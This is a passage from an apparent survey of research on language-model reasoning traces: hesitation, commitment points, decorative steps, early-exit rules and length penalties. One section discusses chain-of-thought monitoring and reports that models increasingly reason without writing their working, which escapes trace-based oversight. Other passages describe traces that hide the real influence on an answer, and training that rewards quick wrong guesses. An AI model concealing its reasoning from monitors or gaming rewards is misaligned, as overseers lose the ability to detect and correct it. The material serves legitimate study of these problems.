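A factor of about two doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The overall rates of 0.038 for R1 and 0.089 for GPT-OSS imply that roughly 15% of R1's turns and 10% of GPT-OSS's came in traces where the probe never dropped below 90%. Most turns came in less confident traces partly because those traces contained most of the steps.

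Still, because the two rates differ by a factor of two, counting the turns in a whole response gives useful evidence of how sure the model was. Before reading a 40-step trace by R1 on MMLU, we might give it a 41% chance of being highly confident, the share among all the traces. If turns occur independently at the two measured rates, the chance rises to about 66% for a trace with no turns and falls to about 14% for a trace with three. Real turns probably cluster, which would make three of them weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

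This kind of comparison can't show that uncertainty causes the hesitation, because hard questions could cause both. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier is better evidence, because adding a low-confidence direction to a model's activations made words like "wait" much more likely.

### The timing of individual turns

If each turn reflected a change of mind, the probe's prediction should change close to it. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in windows of ten steps. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between consecutive steps, then checked whether turns followed more often in windows with a shift than in windows without one.

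The results vary by model and test. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as without one. For GPT-OSS on the same test, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of windows without a shift. On GPQA, R1 showed no such link, and GPT-OSS had fewer reconsiderations after a shift than without one. GPT-OSS's reconsiderations tended to come before shifts, as if writing the doubt had helped to cause the change. These patterns changed substantially with other window lengths and thresholds.

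A trace full of hesitation suggests that the model was unsure at some point, but a particular "wait" doesn't reliably mark the moment when its answer changed. A model that writes "wait, that can't be right" in the 30th paragraph may have dropped the answer ten paragraphs earlier, or may never drop it. This matters for the study of late switches, which relies on the text just before a switch to explain it.

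The poor match might be partly due to the probe. It was trained only to predict the final answer, not to detect brief doubts when they occur. On GPQA, where the probe was less accurate, its errors could produce false shifts and hide real ones.

### The commitment boundary

Probes can show that an answer is present in a model's activations, but not that the text has stopped affecting it. Scalena and colleagues approached the causal question by forcing an answer after every sentence and recording the model's confidence in it. If p_i is this confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

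> i* = the i for which p_i − p_{i−1} is largest

When the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS worked on competition mathematics, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, the boundary came after 43 to 68% of the tokens in GPT-OSS and after only 13 to 23% in Google's Gemma 4. Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and re-checking. The researchers call this text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the decision without affecting it.

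They tested this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS's traces on the 2025 AIME, adding or subtracting up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut the trace off there, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary. Altering half of the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

The text before the boundary clearly matters to the answer. The comparison is weaker evidence about the text after it, because in runs where the later text was altered, the model could still rely on the whole unaltered first part, whereas in the other runs it had only the altered part. The model also did not ignore the later text, since altering half of the numbers there changed the answer in 28% of runs.

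Removing a check that confirms an answer won't change the answer, however carefully the model performed the check. On the plank problem, a model that has reached 3 might count the cuts again and get 3, so its forced answer is 3 before and after the count. But if the count had given 4, the model might have gone back and found a mistake. To find out whether a check matters, researchers have to see what the model does when the check disagrees with the earlier reasoning.

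Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless. They also found that the boundary's position depended more on model family than on problem difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But they kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the outcome and dropped every question that the model could answer correctly at once. Reasoning is most likely to be performative on those dropped questions, so both studies may well be right.

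Before the boundary, many traces passed through other answers, to which the model assigned fairly high probabilities (0.69 on average). These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 against 306 tokens). Different traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same answers. In a typical pair, 71% of the answers that occurred in either trace occurred in both.

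Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign of real deliberation between candidates. But Wang and Zhu found that a forced answer can be an intermediate value of the calculation, so some of these answers may not be candidates. If every solution to a problem includes 12 as a step before reaching 24, the forced answer will repeatedly be 12 at about the same point, even though the model never considered 12 as the solution.

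### Letting the model write a different sentence

Altering a number also produces text that the model would be unlikely to write. Resampling avoids this because the model writes all of the text itself. Researchers have the model continue the reasoning many times, then compare the final answers of continuations that begin with a chosen sentence with those that begin with a different idea.

When Bogdan and colleagues used resampling in *Thought Anchors*, they found that a small number of sentences had an outsized effect, typically those that made a plan or backtracked. When they forced the model to answer partway through its reasoning, calculations had seemed most important instead, but they warned that earlier sentences might already determine what the model calculates. The resampling result is good evidence that some visible changes of direction help determine the answer.

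Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's importance. If the model doesn't write "wait, check the units" at one point, it may write the same thing two sentences later, and the final answers will then hardly differ. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore used repeated resampling to measure how persistently a sentence's content comes back after it is removed. Boppana and colleagues think a thorough analysis of this kind takes too much compute for very large models or very long traces.

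### Checks that the model does not use

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, came closest to testing what happens when a check and the earlier reasoning disagree. For each step of a trace, they changed numbers slightly in the step, in everything before it, or in both, and then forced an answer. Let P(c, s) be the probability of the model's original answer, where c is 1 if the earlier text is intact and 0 if it is altered, and s is 1 or 0 for the step itself. The step's "true-thinking score" is

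> ½ × ( |P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)| + |P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)| )

The first difference measures whether the step is needed when everything before it is correct. The second measures whether the intact step can bring back the answer when the earlier text is wrong. Suppose altering a check on the plank problem lowers the probability of 3 only from 98% to 97% when the earlier lines are intact. When those lines are altered, the probability is 40% with the intact check and 10% with the altered one. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.30), or about 0.16. This check is hardly needed, but it would help if the earlier lines were wrong.

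Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative, meaning that it doesn't affect the answer, if its score is at most 0.005. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, not hesitation.

Some of these steps were self-checks. When the researchers altered the text before a correct check, the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer in one example, but followed it and recovered in another. They then computed a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Adding this direction while the model processed an ignored check led to the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. The model could use the information in these checks but had not been doing so.

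When researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the steps, accuracy stayed about the same. Training a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened in this way cut its average length on held-out problems from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (That is a reduction of a third. The paper's 66% appears to be the share that remained.)

Later steps had higher scores on average, even though text after the commitment boundary has little effect. These findings are compatible because the two measures capture different effects. A late sentence often repeats the answer, so it can restore that answer after the earlier text has been altered. It adds nothing in the original trace, where the earlier text already leads to the same answer.

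Altering numbers is a poor way to test a sentence like "wait, is that right?", which contains none. Such a sentence might affect the answer by leading to a new calculation several lines later, and forcing an answer immediately after the sentence would miss that effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about written checks than about expressions of doubt alone.

### Decoration or real doubt

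The view that visible hesitation is decoration best fits the text after the commitment boundary. The answer rarely changes there, and models sometimes fail to use a check even when it would correct their answer. Datta and colleagues had similarly found hundreds of tokens after the last switch in a typical trace. One possible reason is that a model can learn to write "wait" where others wrote it, without having any doubt of its own. Kou and colleagues traced the word largely to training data.

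But hesitation is too closely related to uncertainty to be only a habit of style. Models turn back about twice as often in less confident traces, and they do so more when researchers lower their confidence. Turning back is also among the steps that most affect the final answer when researchers resample. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, expressions of doubt rose sharply after a planted error, which a habit of style alone would not explain. Most models recovered from the errors.

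Hesitation seems to be a real but noisy signal of doubt, and its strength differs between models. GPT-OSS changed direction more often in its highly confident traces (0.053 times per step) than R1 did in its less confident ones (0.045). Anyone who judged GPT-OSS by R1's rates would wrongly conclude that it was unsure almost all the time. Hesitation rates should therefore be compared only within one model, and preferably within one kind of question.

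Boppana and colleagues explain the mixture using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker is relevant, brief and clear, and gives supported information. Training that rewards correct answers encourages relevance and accuracy, because irrelevant or false steps tend to lead to wrong answers. It doesn't encourage a model to be brief, or to state its conclusion as soon as it has one. On this account, traces should stay on the subject and be mostly true, but go on too long and reveal the answer late.

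### Influences that never appear in the text

Even a trace that caused the answer and accurately reflected the model's confidence could leave out a factor that affected the answer. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models relied on inserted hints or on biases without acknowledging them. Arcuschin and colleagues found another example by asking models opposite questions. Each trace looked reasonable by itself, and only comparing the traces revealed the preference.

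The triangle problem from Claude Opus 4.6's training is the clearest example of how the three claims differ. The conflict was visible in the trace, but the algebra did not determine the final answer, and the trace never mentioned the memorised answer that probably did.

Oscillation can thus be a useful warning when the text gives no reason for it. If a model keeps returning to an answer that its own calculation has ruled out, something outside the written argument may be favouring that answer, though the trace won't show what it is. A lack of oscillation doesn't show that a trace is faithful, because the traces that Arcuschin and colleagues studied often contained smooth arguments for an answer that the model favoured for unstated reasons.

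### Using traces for oversight

These distinctions also matter to developers who monitor traces for misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning in human language gives developers a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They called this monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* later concluded that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

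A trace can be useful for monitoring without being faithful in every sense. A monitor that looks for signs of a harmful plan can succeed even if half of the steps don't affect the answer and the expressions of doubt come at the wrong moments. Its success depends much more on whether the relevant reasoning appears in the text at all. That is most likely when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning, as with R1 on the GPQA questions. When the model can do the task without writing, the text may add little to what its actions already show.

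The range of such tasks is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) shows that base models that predict text better are also better at solving problems without a written trace, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take at most about 6 minutes.

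If so, the performative pattern that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions should spread to questions that are now hard. A probe could still work then, but it needs access to the model's internals and detects only what its developers trained it to detect.

Training might also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace carries more information about its output. This stage made traces more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It directly addresses the link between trace and answer, but it is less clear that it would make a trace complete, because a trace can predict an answer perfectly without containing the model's reason for preferring it.

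## Stopping a trace while it runs

The software that runs a model can end a trace by inserting the end-of-thinking marker before the model writes it. Researchers call this early exit. It could save tokens after a model has settled on an answer, and might also keep the model from abandoning a correct one. Choosing when to stop is difficult without an answer key to check against.

### The decision at each step

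As before, π_t is the chance that the model's current answer is correct, and Φ_t the chance that its final answer will be. Let λ be the accuracy a user would give up to save one token, and N_t the expected number of tokens still to come. If the only alternative to stopping now is to let the trace finish, stopping is better when

> π_t + λ × N_t > Φ_t

The value of computation can be used to decide whether a trace should continue. Suppose a user would give up one percentage point of accuracy to save 2,000 tokens, and the trace has about 4,000 tokens left. The model should continue only if finishing the trace would raise its chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points.

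The software can't observe either probability, so it needs a signal that stands in for them. In their survey of early exit, Nguyen and colleagues describe the existing methods as versions of one loop:

1. Let the model write until the next checkpoint, which may be a fixed number of tokens, a new paragraph or a word such as "wait".
2. Compute a signal from the trace so far, such as a forced answer or the model's confidence.
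3. If the signal passes a threshold, insert the end-of-thinking marker and let the model reply. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Each forced answer in step 2 uses tokens that the model would not otherwise have written, so a rule that checks often can use more tokens than it saves.

### The same answer several times in a row

*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) proposed stopping a trace once the forced answer stops changing. The method follows the answer trajectory and ends the trace when the last k answers are the same, which makes hold-for-k smoothing a stopping rule.

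Suppose a model works on the plank problem, where the correct answer is 3, and the software forces an answer every 200 tokens:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If each forced answer takes 20 tokens, different values of k give these results:

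| Rule | Stops at check | Answer | Tokens used | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 2 | 4 | 4 (wrong) | 880 | 63% |
| k = 3 | 9 | 3 | 1,980 | 18% |
| k = 4 | 10 | 3 | 2,200 | 8% |
| No early exit | – | 3 | 2,400 | 0% |

With k = 2, the rule stops the trace during the oscillation and returns the wrong answer. Setting k = 4 avoids this error but uses 1,320 more tokens and saves very little.

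A larger k, which requires more matching answers in a row, isn't always safer. If the correct answer is 3 and the forced answers run 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, then k = 2 stops on the correct answer and k = 4 stops on the wrong one. If the model alternates between 3 and 4 to the end, no k above 1 stops it, so the checks use extra compute without shortening the trace.

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) describe a real trace in which a 7-billion-parameter R1 model gave the wrong forced answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. A rule that stops after k identical answers in a row would have stopped the trace after 256 tokens with k = 3, and would have accepted the wrong answer even with k = 10.

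They then tried 3,520 variants of the rule on stored traces from two small models and three sets of mathematics problems. The variants differed mainly in how many recent answers they used and what share of those had to agree. None met any of the three standards for accuracy and savings that the researchers had set in advance. On the problems used for training, 478 variants had passed at least one standard, so a study that tested on a single set of problems could easily have reported success.

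Requiring more agreement helped at first, but then mostly reduced the savings:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model would later have abandoned | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

Repeated forced answers are weak evidence that a model has settled on an answer, because the same prompt can keep producing the same premature guess. When Mo and colleagues used two different prompts at the same point of a trace, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the final third. They also classified 134 stops on wrong answers by hand and found that the model had settled on the wrong answer in only about a quarter of them.

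The rule also did badly outside mathematics. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model 768 questions on logic, reading and science, with at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Stopping after ten matching answers gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, while forcing an answer at the limit gave 84.6%. On one set of logic puzzles, the rule scored 41.0%, while a small trained classifier using the model's internal state before any reasoning scored 58.2%.

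DEER, a rule based on the model's confidence, makes the model answer at words such as "wait" and stops the trace if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, DEER lost 0.5 points of accuracy when it saved 28% of tokens, while the best of the 3,520 agreement rules lost 6.0 points for the same saving.

### Uncertainty after an inserted end marker

A full forced answer may not be necessary. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, insert the end-of-thinking marker after each paragraph and look only at the probabilities for the next token. (EAT stands for "entropy after" the marker.) The signal is the entropy of those probabilities, E = −Σ p log p, which is close to zero when one token is almost certain and larger when several are plausible. The rule keeps a moving average M and a moving variance V, and updates them after every paragraph:

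> M ← (1 − α) × M + α × E
>
> V ← (1 − α) × V + α × (E − M)²

With α = 0.2, these mostly reflect the last five paragraphs. After a correction for the starting values, the rule stops the trace when V falls below a threshold δ. If the trace has to continue, the model takes the marker back out, so each check takes about as much compute as generating one token.

On two sets of mathematics problems, the rule used 12 to 22% fewer tokens than giving every question the same limit, with no loss of accuracy. A small model can also compute the entropy from a larger model's trace. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way.

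The rule measures whether the model's uncertainty has stopped changing, but the answer can change while the uncertainty stays the same. If a model assigns 95% probability to 3 and 5% to 4, and later the reverse, the entropy is 0.20 both times. If the model stays at 50% for each, the entropy stays at 0.69, so V would fall and the rule would stop the trace even though the model hadn't settled on an answer.

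The researchers report the opposite problem on questions the model can't solve, where V often stays above the threshold and the model uses its whole budget. Their results on the GPQA science benchmark include only questions the model eventually answered reliably, so they leave out many of the cases where the rule saves least. The signal is also likely to be weak for programs and other long answers, because the first token reveals little about the rest.

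### When the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues look for repetition in the reasoning before they check the answer. Their method, PUMA, uses a small language model to turn each paragraph into a vector. They trained this model to place paragraphs that repeat earlier work close together, and paragraphs that make progress further apart. The method then works as follows:

1. Flag a paragraph if the cosine similarity between its vector and the previous paragraph's is above 0.35.
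2. At each flagged paragraph, force an answer and compute the model's confidence in it, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.
3. Stop if two successive flagged paragraphs give the same answer, the first confidence is above 0.98, and the second is no more than 0.03 lower.

An oscillating trace may well produce similar paragraphs, since it repeats the same arguments, but it will usually fail step 3 because the answers differ. PUMA therefore has a fallback. After 50 paragraphs, it ends the trace if it finds a run of repetitive paragraphs and the model has given some answer with a confidence of at least 0.8.

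Across five models and five sets of mathematics and science questions, PUMA cut token use by 26.2% while average accuracy stayed about the same. The checks all seem to matter. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the test for repetition raised the token savings from 35.6% to 46.0% but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, and removing the confidence threshold lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

The fallback accounted for more than a third of that model's savings. In most of the traces it ended, the answer was wrong with or without early exit, so stopping them saved tokens but did not improve accuracy. PUMA also needs traces that divide cleanly into steps, and its developers expect it may need adjusting for new subjects.

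### The model's own preference for ending

The probability that a model gives the end-of-thinking marker is itself a stopping signal. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that this signal is good but that ordinary random sampling hides it. Their method, SAGE, searches over several traces:

1. Keep m partial traces.
2. Sample 2m possible next steps for each.
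3. Score every extended trace by the average log-probability of its tokens, and keep the m best.
4. Finish when a trace ends with the end-of-thinking marker.

In an earlier version that worked token by token, the marker was nearly always the most probable next token when it first appeared among the candidates on a high-scoring trace. On 100 mathematics problems, this version with m = 4 got 92% right with an average of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling.

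Those token counts cover only the trace that the search returns. The software developed four traces at once, so the total computation was probably larger than for one ordinary trace. Choosing the best of several traces could also raise accuracy even if the model could not detect when to stop.

A further comparison gives better evidence of a stopping preference. Huang and colleagues ranked traces only by the probability of their latest token. Accuracy was 79% when they accepted the end marker anywhere among the eight most probable tokens, and 89% when they accepted it only among the top four. The marker's rank therefore contains information about whether the model is ready to answer.

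This doesn't yet give a simple rule for stopping a single trace. Even on a good short trace, the marker may have a fairly low probability, so random sampling can easily miss it. SAGE may be more useful for producing short traces to train on than for saving computation while a model answers.

### An audit of ten methods

Developers of early-exit methods usually test them on models and questions they choose themselves. Nguyen and colleagues instead tested ten methods on the same traces. These came from five open models, each with at most about 20 billion parameters, working through eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and factual accuracy.

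For each question, the model first wrote one complete trace of up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers then ran each stopping method on that trace, giving it only the text up to the current checkpoint. When a method stopped the trace, the model wrote a reply from that point. This design removes differences due to random sampling of the trace, but it also excludes methods such as SAGE that change the trace itself.

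The researchers compared each method with answering at once, with full thinking, and with an oracle that used the answer key to pick the smallest of several token budgets that gave a correct answer. Let a_0 and a_H be the accuracies of answering at once and of the oracle, and C_H the oracle's token use. If a method has accuracy a and uses C tokens, including its checks, its efficiency score is essentially

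> (a − a_0) / (a_H − a_0) × min(1, C_H / C)

Suppose answering at once gives 40% and the oracle 90%. A method that reaches 80% with twice the oracle's tokens scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These are the results on mathematics and science, with accuracy in per cent and the efficiency score in brackets:

| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
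| Answering at once | 29.7 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 29.7 |
| Full thinking | 59.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| Oracle | 70.1 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 59.0 (0.40) | 82.4 (0.19) | 80.2 (0.15) | 84.1 (0.18) | 74.9 (0.18) |
| EntroCut | 57.4 (0.40) | 77.3 (0.38) | 70.0 (0.27) | 74.1 (0.21) | 70.9 (0.35) |
| DEER | 57.3 (0.40) | 77.3 (0.38) | 68.6 (0.22) | 74.0 (0.19) | 71.5 (0.33) |
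| PUMA | 56.4 (0.40) | 79.9 (0.28) | 65.1 (0.11) | 78.4 (0.17) | 72.0 (0.27) |
| Answer Convergence | 57.7 (0.39) | 74.1 (0.29) | 65.6 (0.16) | 72.1 (0.16) | 70.5 (0.23) |
| Thought Calibration | 49.3 (0.24) | 66.1 (0.22) | 30.8 (0.02) | 51.9 (0.04) | 55.3 (0.16) |

Statistical Early Exit, which uses a measure of uncertainty, kept the accuracy of full thinking, but its other results also barely differed from those of full thinking. Every other method lost accuracy on all five models. EntroCut, which is based on entropy, and DEER had the best efficiency scores but lost 2 to 12 points of accuracy. Thought Calibration uses a trained classifier on the model's internal states, much like the probe-based exit of Boppana and colleagues, but did far worse here than their probe did on general-knowledge questions.

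The methods also did worse than in their developers' own tests. PUMA lost between 2.5 and 15.1 points, although its developers, Min and colleagues, had found no average loss. Results for the same method can differ even more between two outside tests. Answer Convergence lost 1 to 15 points in the audit, but 23 to 59 points when Min and colleagues ran it on three other models. DEER used 22% fewer tokens on one of those models, but its many trial answers raised token use to about four times the normal number on science questions with another model.

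This is probably partly because Mo and colleagues searched for good DEER thresholds, while the audit mostly used each method's default settings. But anyone who uses a default threshold with a new model faces the same problem.

Savings were harder to get outside mathematics and science. In programming, the best efficiency score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. On the factual tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% when DEER stopped its reasoning partway, lower than the 52.4% it scored when it answered without reasoning.

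### Three ways to stop badly

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the failed exits into three groups, which they call traps:

- **Exiting too early:** the method stops before the model has a reliable answer.
- **Reasoning collapse:** the method passes a point where the answer was correct, and the model never recovers that answer at any later point tested.
- **Noisy alternation:** the answer changes between correct and wrong at least ten times over the trace.

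The published breakdown covers GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B. Exiting too early was the most common failure for most methods on both models. Collapse and alternation caused fewer failures overall, but methods often ended with a wrong answer on traces that showed either pattern.

This makes the large gains from oracle stopping, such as those in the study by Caldarella and colleagues, much less promising. An oracle stops only when the answer is correct, so it gets every benefit of stopping and never makes the most common mistake, which is exiting too early. In the audit's mathematics and science tests, the oracle beat full thinking by 6 to 11 points, while most usable methods did worse than full thinking.

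Lucky guesses can also inflate an oracle's score. *Settle* (2026) let in fewer of them by using hindsight to stop each trace at the first correct answer that stayed correct at every later check. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 94.4%. In a separate run with a limit of 16,000, accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%, so most of the first gain probably came from traces that had found the answer but hit the limit before replying. The possible reduction in tokens was large in both runs. With the higher limit, hindsight cut the average trace from 4,809 tokens to 2,065.

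### When the marker does not end the reasoning

After software inserts an end-of-thinking marker, a model may continue reasoning in its reply. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often four models later wrote a second end marker. When DEER inserted the first marker, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16% of those from a 14-billion-parameter R1 model, but in about 2% or less for the other two models. No model wrote a second marker when it had written the first itself. The R1 model did so most often when early exit had removed most of the trace.

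The text before the second marker often contained words such as "wait", and it was longer when early exit had removed more reasoning. On average, DEER shortened QwQ's traces from 4,868 to 2,707 tokens, but the model's replies grew from 636 to 2,282. This reduced the trace by 44%, but the trace and reply together by only 9%, not counting the tokens used for DEER's trial answers.

Continued reasoning in the reply can also hide a bad stopping decision. Koh and colleagues increased the R1 model's attention to the inserted marker, which made it much more likely to answer directly. Among 99 mathematics responses that had continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. In some of these cases, the model had been using the reply to finish work that the exit rule had cut off.

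A simpler remedy is to insert a short phrase just before the marker to announce the answer. In the R1 model, this cut the share of responses with a second marker from 16.3% to 0.1% and the average reply from 1,252 to 444 tokens. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 74.6%.

An early exit can also leave a correct answer with a weaker explanation. In the audit, a language model scored how well the shortened traces supported correct answers, on a scale from 10 to 100. On a test of common misconceptions, shortened traces from every method examined scored about 10 or more points lower than full traces.

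### Confidence that rises with length

Rules such as DEER and PUMA assume that a high-confidence answer is probably right. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a reason this assumption might fail in long traces. In their model, the first few steps commit the language model to a hypothesis, and each later step makes that hypothesis look more consistent. Confidence then grows with length whether or not the hypothesis is correct, so a wrong answer will eventually pass any threshold that confidence can reach.

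One study tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 47 trick questions, with instructions that asked for different amounts of reasoning. Accuracy was 46.1% with no reasoning, 73.2% with a little, 65.3% with a medium amount and 73.9% with the most. The dip at the medium amount fits the study's hypothesis, but it could easily be chance. Only 42% of all the responses in the study were usable, and the model was not trained to write long traces.

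The overall trend goes against the paper's title. From no reasoning to the most reasoning, average stated confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, while accuracy rose by 28 points, so the gap between them halved. The paper's calibration errors, which range from 0.015 to 0.104, are smaller than the gaps between average confidence and accuracy. That is impossible under the paper's definition of calibration error, so those errors can't support the title's claim.

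The results do show a different danger for stopping rules, because a model whose stated confidence is 95% before it has reasoned would pass a 95% threshold immediately on many questions, when fewer than half of its answers were right. DEER and PUMA use token probabilities instead of stated confidence, but their thresholds also need to be set from the particular model's accuracy on similar questions.

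### Wasted tokens and lost answers

Early exit can reduce verbose overthinking. On mathematics and science, the best-supported approaches are to check the model's confidence at natural breaks in the reasoning, as DEER does, or to combine confidence with a test for repetition, as PUMA does. Both can save a quarter or more of the tokens on some models, but accuracy falls by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10 points. Repeated agreement is useful as one condition among several but unreliable by itself. The entropy rule takes little compute and is promising, but the audit did not include it.

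The case for stopping a trace to save a correct answer is much weaker. When Mo and colleagues required 12 matching answers before stopping, the rule stopped 216 traces on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. The model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these traces, almost ten times as many as the 16 in which it would have lost a correct one. In the other 45, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

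Min and colleagues attribute PUMA's slight gain in average accuracy to stopping models before they drift away from correct answers. But in the three models they report in detail, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points on both the 500 mathematics problems and a set of olympiad problems. The gains came from the science questions and the AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, so a 10-point rise there means three more problems solved.

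The audit's clearest sign of recovered answers is R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the factual tests, which rose from 54.0% with full thinking to 56.5% with DEER. Several other methods also beat full thinking. Thinking adds little on these tests, and on one of them, after reaching a correct answer, this model went on to a wrong one about 21% of the time, so stopping early puts less accuracy at risk. DEER still recovered only 2.5 of the 19 points by which the oracle beat full thinking.

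These signals show whether a model has settled on an answer, but it can settle as firmly on a wrong answer as on a right one. A stopping rule that keeps correct answers and still lets the model fix wrong ones would also need evidence of correctness that doesn't come from the model's confidence, such as the result of running a program against test cases.

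## Setting the amount of thinking in advance

A stopping rule requires evaluating each trace as it runs, but developers and users can also influence the amount of thinking beforehand. A developer can train the model to write less, a user can choose an effort level, and software can run several short traces and take a vote among their answers.

### A penalty on length

The simplest way to train a model to think less is to subtract something from its reward for every token:

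> reward = c − λ × T

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the length in thousands of tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes two traces for a hard problem. In one it works carefully and gets the right answer after 8,000 tokens, and in the other it guesses wrong after 1,000.

| Trace | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
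| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.05 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0.2, the wrong guess gets the higher reward, so training makes guessing more likely. This happens whenever λ is above 1/7 (about 0.14), because the correct trace is 7,000 tokens longer.

A very small λ can also cause problems if training divides by the spread of rewards, as DeepSeek's formula does. Suppose both answers are wrong and λ is 0.001. The rewards are −0.008 and −0.001, which become advantages of −1 and +1. Training then strongly pushes the model to give up quickly on questions where it may need to think longer. A developer can avoid this by penalising length only when the answer is right, and by capping the penalty so that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

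Methods that reward short traces tend to lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared five of them on three small models and 500 mathematics problems. The methods removed about a quarter to a half of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.3 points. On the AIME competitions, they produced some gains and some losses of up to about 2 points.

### Removing only the text after the answer

A length penalty applies equally to the step that finds the answer and to the sixth re-check. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*.

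In the usual training recipe, the advantages in a group of responses add up to zero, so training encourages re-checking on balance only if it is more common in right responses than in wrong ones. This was true of a 4-billion-parameter model early in training, when right responses repeated their final answer slightly more often than wrong responses to the same question. Checking words then became more frequent as training went on, both before and after the right answer first appeared. The difference in repetition doesn't show that repeating an answer helps, since a wrong response may switch between several answers and so repeat each one less.

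Their method edits the model's own traces during training:

1. Find the first sentence at which the trace contains the correct answer.
2. From there on, add the words "Final Answer" after each sentence and let the model finish. Cut the trace at the first sentence where the model gives the correct answer and ends its thinking.
3. Let the model write a new reply from the shortened trace, and keep the edit only if the reply is correct too.
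4. Put the edited trace in the same group as the original. An edited right trace scores 1, an unedited right trace 0 and a wrong trace −1.
5. Ignore the shared opening when training on the original, so that any penalty falls only on the text after the cut.

This training pushes hardest against extra text on questions the model already handles well. If the model gets every trace right and the software can shorten them all, the edited traces have an advantage of +1 and the originals −1, so training discourages the surplus text. If there are instead two original traces, one right and one wrong, the group contains the right trace, its edit, the wrong trace and an unedited copy of the wrong trace. Their scores are 0, 1, −1 and −1, and the original right trace still has an advantage of +0.3.

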